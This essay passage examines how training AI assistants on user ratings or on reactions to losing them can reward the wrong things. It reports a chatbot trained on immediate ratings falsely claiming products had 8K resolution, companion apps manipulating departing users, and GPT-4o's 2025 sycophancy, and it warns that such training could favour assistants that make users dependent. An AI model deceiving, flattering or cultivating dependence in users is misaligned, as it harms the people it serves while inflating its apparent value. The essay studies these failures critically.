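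Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to her, and buying one without it is worth −1. A chatbot persuades her that a certain television is 90% likely to have 8K, so the foresight value of buying that television is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the simulation puts the chance at 10%, the hindsight value is −0.8. Training on foresight rewards the chatbot for its claim, while training on hindsight penalises it.

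Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. The researchers scored each customer's *true utility* as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that did not meet their requirement. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

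When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, it stated that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, both measures rose, and it correctly stated that none of the products had 8K resolution. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

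Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
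| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers much worse off.

This is good evidence that delaying feedback can remove one kind of forecasting error, being wrong about the facts. The chatbot could no longer benefit from a false claim about a television. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot has no incentive to distort it.

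People would still mispredict their feelings. Someone who reads a simulated story in which they move abroad and rarely see their sister has to imagine how that would feel, so the impact bias can still distort their rating. They also haven't adapted to the move or found substitutes. And a simulation can show only what its model of the world contains, so a simulated closure of the park might have left out its effect on friendships between neighbours.

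The losses in the human study were also simpler than most real ones. Researchers told participants what they needed, so nobody had to work out what they valued, and nobody had to keep a bad television. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that they had missed a good product. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations, in which consequences unfold over a long time, would need a more adaptable simulation.

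### How the question changes the answer

A developer who asked people about losses would also have to choose the wording. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how much wording matters, using a simple game in which a vehicle drives around a grid. It loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

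People might judge a path by the points it collects or by its *regret*, which here is a technical quantity, not a feeling. Regret measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. If the best move from a junction would lead to a final score of 40 and turning left could lead to 34 at most, turning left has a regret of 6. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that regret predicted people's preferences between paths better than points did.

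Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes" and a third which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes made answers fit the points better, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved answers towards regret, but by too little to rule out chance. Each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up. The only statistically significant shift was an unintended one, towards regret.

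Questions about loss could differ in a similar way. "How would you feel if the park closed?" prompts people to report their first reaction. "How much worse would your street be after a year of using the alternatives?" comes closer to measuring removal value, which, like technical regret, depends on the best available alternative. The experiments suggest that rewording can help, but that developers should test whether a new question has the effect they want.

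Teaching people how to judge the paths had a larger effect than changing the question. In the game, the researchers knew how many points everything was worth, so they could check whether the reward functions learned from the answers led to good driving. But nobody knows the correct value of a park, so researchers couldn't check answers about one in the same way. If they taught residents to subtract the value of the canal path from the value of the park, the residents' answers would fit the formula better but might partly reflect what they were taught rather than what they value.

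People's beliefs about an AI system also affect their judgements. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but not for a car that may swerve. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed which behaviour they preferred. Similarly, users might mind losing a chatbot much less if the company convinces them, rightly or wrongly, that its replacement is excellent.

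### Rewarding a system for being missed

If a company solved these problems and trained an assistant to maximise how much worse off its users would be without it, the training would reward the assistant for making itself hard to leave.

The size of a loss is the difference between life with something and life after losing it. An assistant can increase that difference by making life better for people who have the assistant or worse for people who lose it. For example, one version of an assistant might help a woman and leave the rest of her life alone. Another might help her less, while she gradually stops seeing friends and forgets how to do her own accounts. Losing the second version could leave her worse off than if she had never had an assistant.

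| | With the assistant | After losing it | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful version | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Dependence-building version | 75 | 50 | 25 |

Training on the size of the loss favours the second version, although she is worse off with it both before and after the loss. More accurate measurement would not solve this, because the figures in the table are already exact. A cruder measure, such as distress or the price people demand, would make the problem worse.

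Comparing her life with the assistant to her life if she had never had it ranks the two versions correctly, since the helpful one is worth 15 and the other is worth 5. But that comparison measures how much the assistant benefits her, which researchers could estimate without anyone's reaction to a loss by giving some people access later than others.

If training reinforces the assistant's habits that come before strong loss reactions, it will reinforce some that create dependence, even if the assistant never plans to create it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about companies that train personal AI systems to keep users.

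Existing products do several things that would increase such a reward. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that the manipulative messages companion apps send to departing users keep them talking. The messages work partly by making users curious and partly by provoking them to object, so people can stay longer without enjoying it. The idea is older than AI, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) mentions websites that imply a user is a disappointment for declining an offer.

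A company can also make leaving harder without manipulating anyone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots. One user found that most of their older chats had disappeared. Another could have rebuilt their companion on a different service but thought it would not feel the same. Some users began keeping their own archives. If a company made conversations easy to export, its users would lose less by leaving, so its assistant would earn a lower reward.

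Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can make the alternatives less appealing. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites an experiment in which prolonged use of a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They also turned to close friends and family for advice less often. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a reward based on sadness at parting would have favoured the warmer versions, even though these did not measurably improve well-being.

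This evidence doesn't come from systems trained on loss reactions. Designers may have chosen some of these features deliberately, so it is unknown how quickly training would produce them. Loss reactions are also hard to train on. Someone who gets ten replies a day for a year and then loses the assistant has received 3,650 replies but has had only one loss reaction. A training algorithm would have to estimate which replies made her miss the assistant. KTO avoids this problem because every reply has its own label.

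An AI system has less incentive to make itself indispensable when it learns from people's reactions to losing something else. A planning assistant that learned from reactions to park closures, for example, would gain nothing by making people depend on it. But if its reward depended on avoiding angry reactions, it might earn a high reward by closing parks so gradually that nobody noticed, or by closing them where residents had learned to expect little.

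### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Training on ratings has already caused a related problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

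The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that any training on thumbs-up data is risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

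OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it trusted the positive results and released the model.

An AI system can improve its ratings by flattering users, and strengthen their reactions to losing it by making them dependent, without helping anyone. Dependence would probably be harder to detect and reverse than flattery. In a trial of two versions, people would be more upset at losing the one that made them dependent, so the company might conclude that it was better. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring an earlier model would not bring back a user's lost friendships or skills, and taking away the harmful version would itself cause distress.

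OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people later resent. It would help less with dependence, since someone who has given up the alternatives may still be satisfied with what is left.

### Four ways to collect the evidence

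Developers could still learn from losses without making them the goal of training. There are several ways to collect the evidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Consent | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outages | Real loss, usually too short for people to adjust | Low | Nobody agrees to the loss, but researchers don't cause it | Hard to fake, but dependence strengthens reactions |
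| Paid abstention | Real loss that can last for weeks | High | Clear | Hard to fake, but dependence strengthens reactions |
| Imagined removal | Weak on later feelings, better on reasons | Very low | Simple | Easy |
| Delayed judgement | Good for consequences that people can see | Moderate | Simple | Harder when independent facts are available |

An outage takes a service away from everyone at once, including people who would never join a study, so researchers can use it to learn who relies on the service and for what. The New York newspaper strike revealed uses that readers had not mentioned when asked why newspapers mattered. But the timing of an outage affects which losses researchers see. A four-hour failure on a Tuesday afternoon would interrupt office workers but miss people who talk to a chatbot because they can't sleep. Researchers also rarely have measurements from just before an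 outage. If a company deliberately caused outages to study them, it would be experimenting on users without their consent.

Paying people to give up a service for a time lets researchers choose participants at random and question them before and after, but it costs too much to replace ordinary preference data. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, paying 580 people $102 each would have cost about $59,000 and taken four weeks. OpenAI's contractors ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Collecting that many loss reactions at the Facebook price would cost about $3.4 million, and each would reflect a whole month rather than a particular reply. The method also misses people who refuse the money, who may have the most to lose. Researchers should not offer such payments to someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis.

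Asking people to imagine a loss takes very little effort, so it is the only one of these methods that could easily produce as much data as ordinary ratings. It is also the easiest to manipulate. An assistant that often reminded users how much it did for them could make the imagined loss seem worse without changing what they would actually lose. Imagined removal is probably best used to suggest what to investigate. For example, if many people say they would miss being able to ask embarrassing medical questions, researchers can check whether those people have anywhere else to ask.

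Asking people to judge an AI system's advice later doesn't require anyone to lose the system. If someone left a job on an assistant's advice, the company could ask them three months later whether they were glad they had. It would learn about real consequences, which a simulation can only estimate. But the person may have rationalised the decision, forgotten what the assistant said or stopped using the service, which would make them harder to reach. If they have talked to the assistant about the decision every day since, it may also have influenced their verdict. Asking about checkable facts, such as whether they found another job, would make the answer harder to distort.

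Developers could sensibly start with imagined removal because it is cheap, then use delayed judgements to check the most important answers. They could reserve paid abstention for cases where the first two methods disagree and the decision matters enough to justify the cost.

### Auditing instead of training

An audit measures how a model affects people without feeding the results back into its training. Loss evidence is safer to use this way because the model isn't rewarded for being missed. An audit also needs far less data than training does. A few hundred people could be enough to detect a large problem, though not to train a reward model.

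However, keeping the results out of training isn't enough. In April 2025, OpenAI used user trials to help decide whether to release a model it had already trained, and the results still favoured the sycophantic one. If a company tested ten versions of an assistant and always released the one people missed most, its products could become more addictive even though no model had trained on the results.

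An audit should therefore treat a strong loss reaction as a reason to investigate, not as a good score. De Freitas suggests that auditors ask whether a feature supports users or stops them from leaving. Researchers could help answer this by comparing people who have lost the assistant with similar people who never had it. In the invented example, users of both versions would be upset at losing the assistant. But those who lost the helpful version would score 70, the same as people who never had an assistant, while those who lost the other version would score only 50. That 20-point gap would be evidence of harm, but a company that looked only at the size of the loss would count it as part of the assistant's value.

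The comparison is easiest for a new product, because a company can give some people access later than others. For an established chatbot, people who have never used it may differ from its users in many ways, and researchers can't measure what users were like before they started. They could instead follow users for several months after the loss. If users gradually recovered their skills and friendships, that would suggest the assistant had been displacing those skills and friendships, although users might also do better because they had time to adjust.
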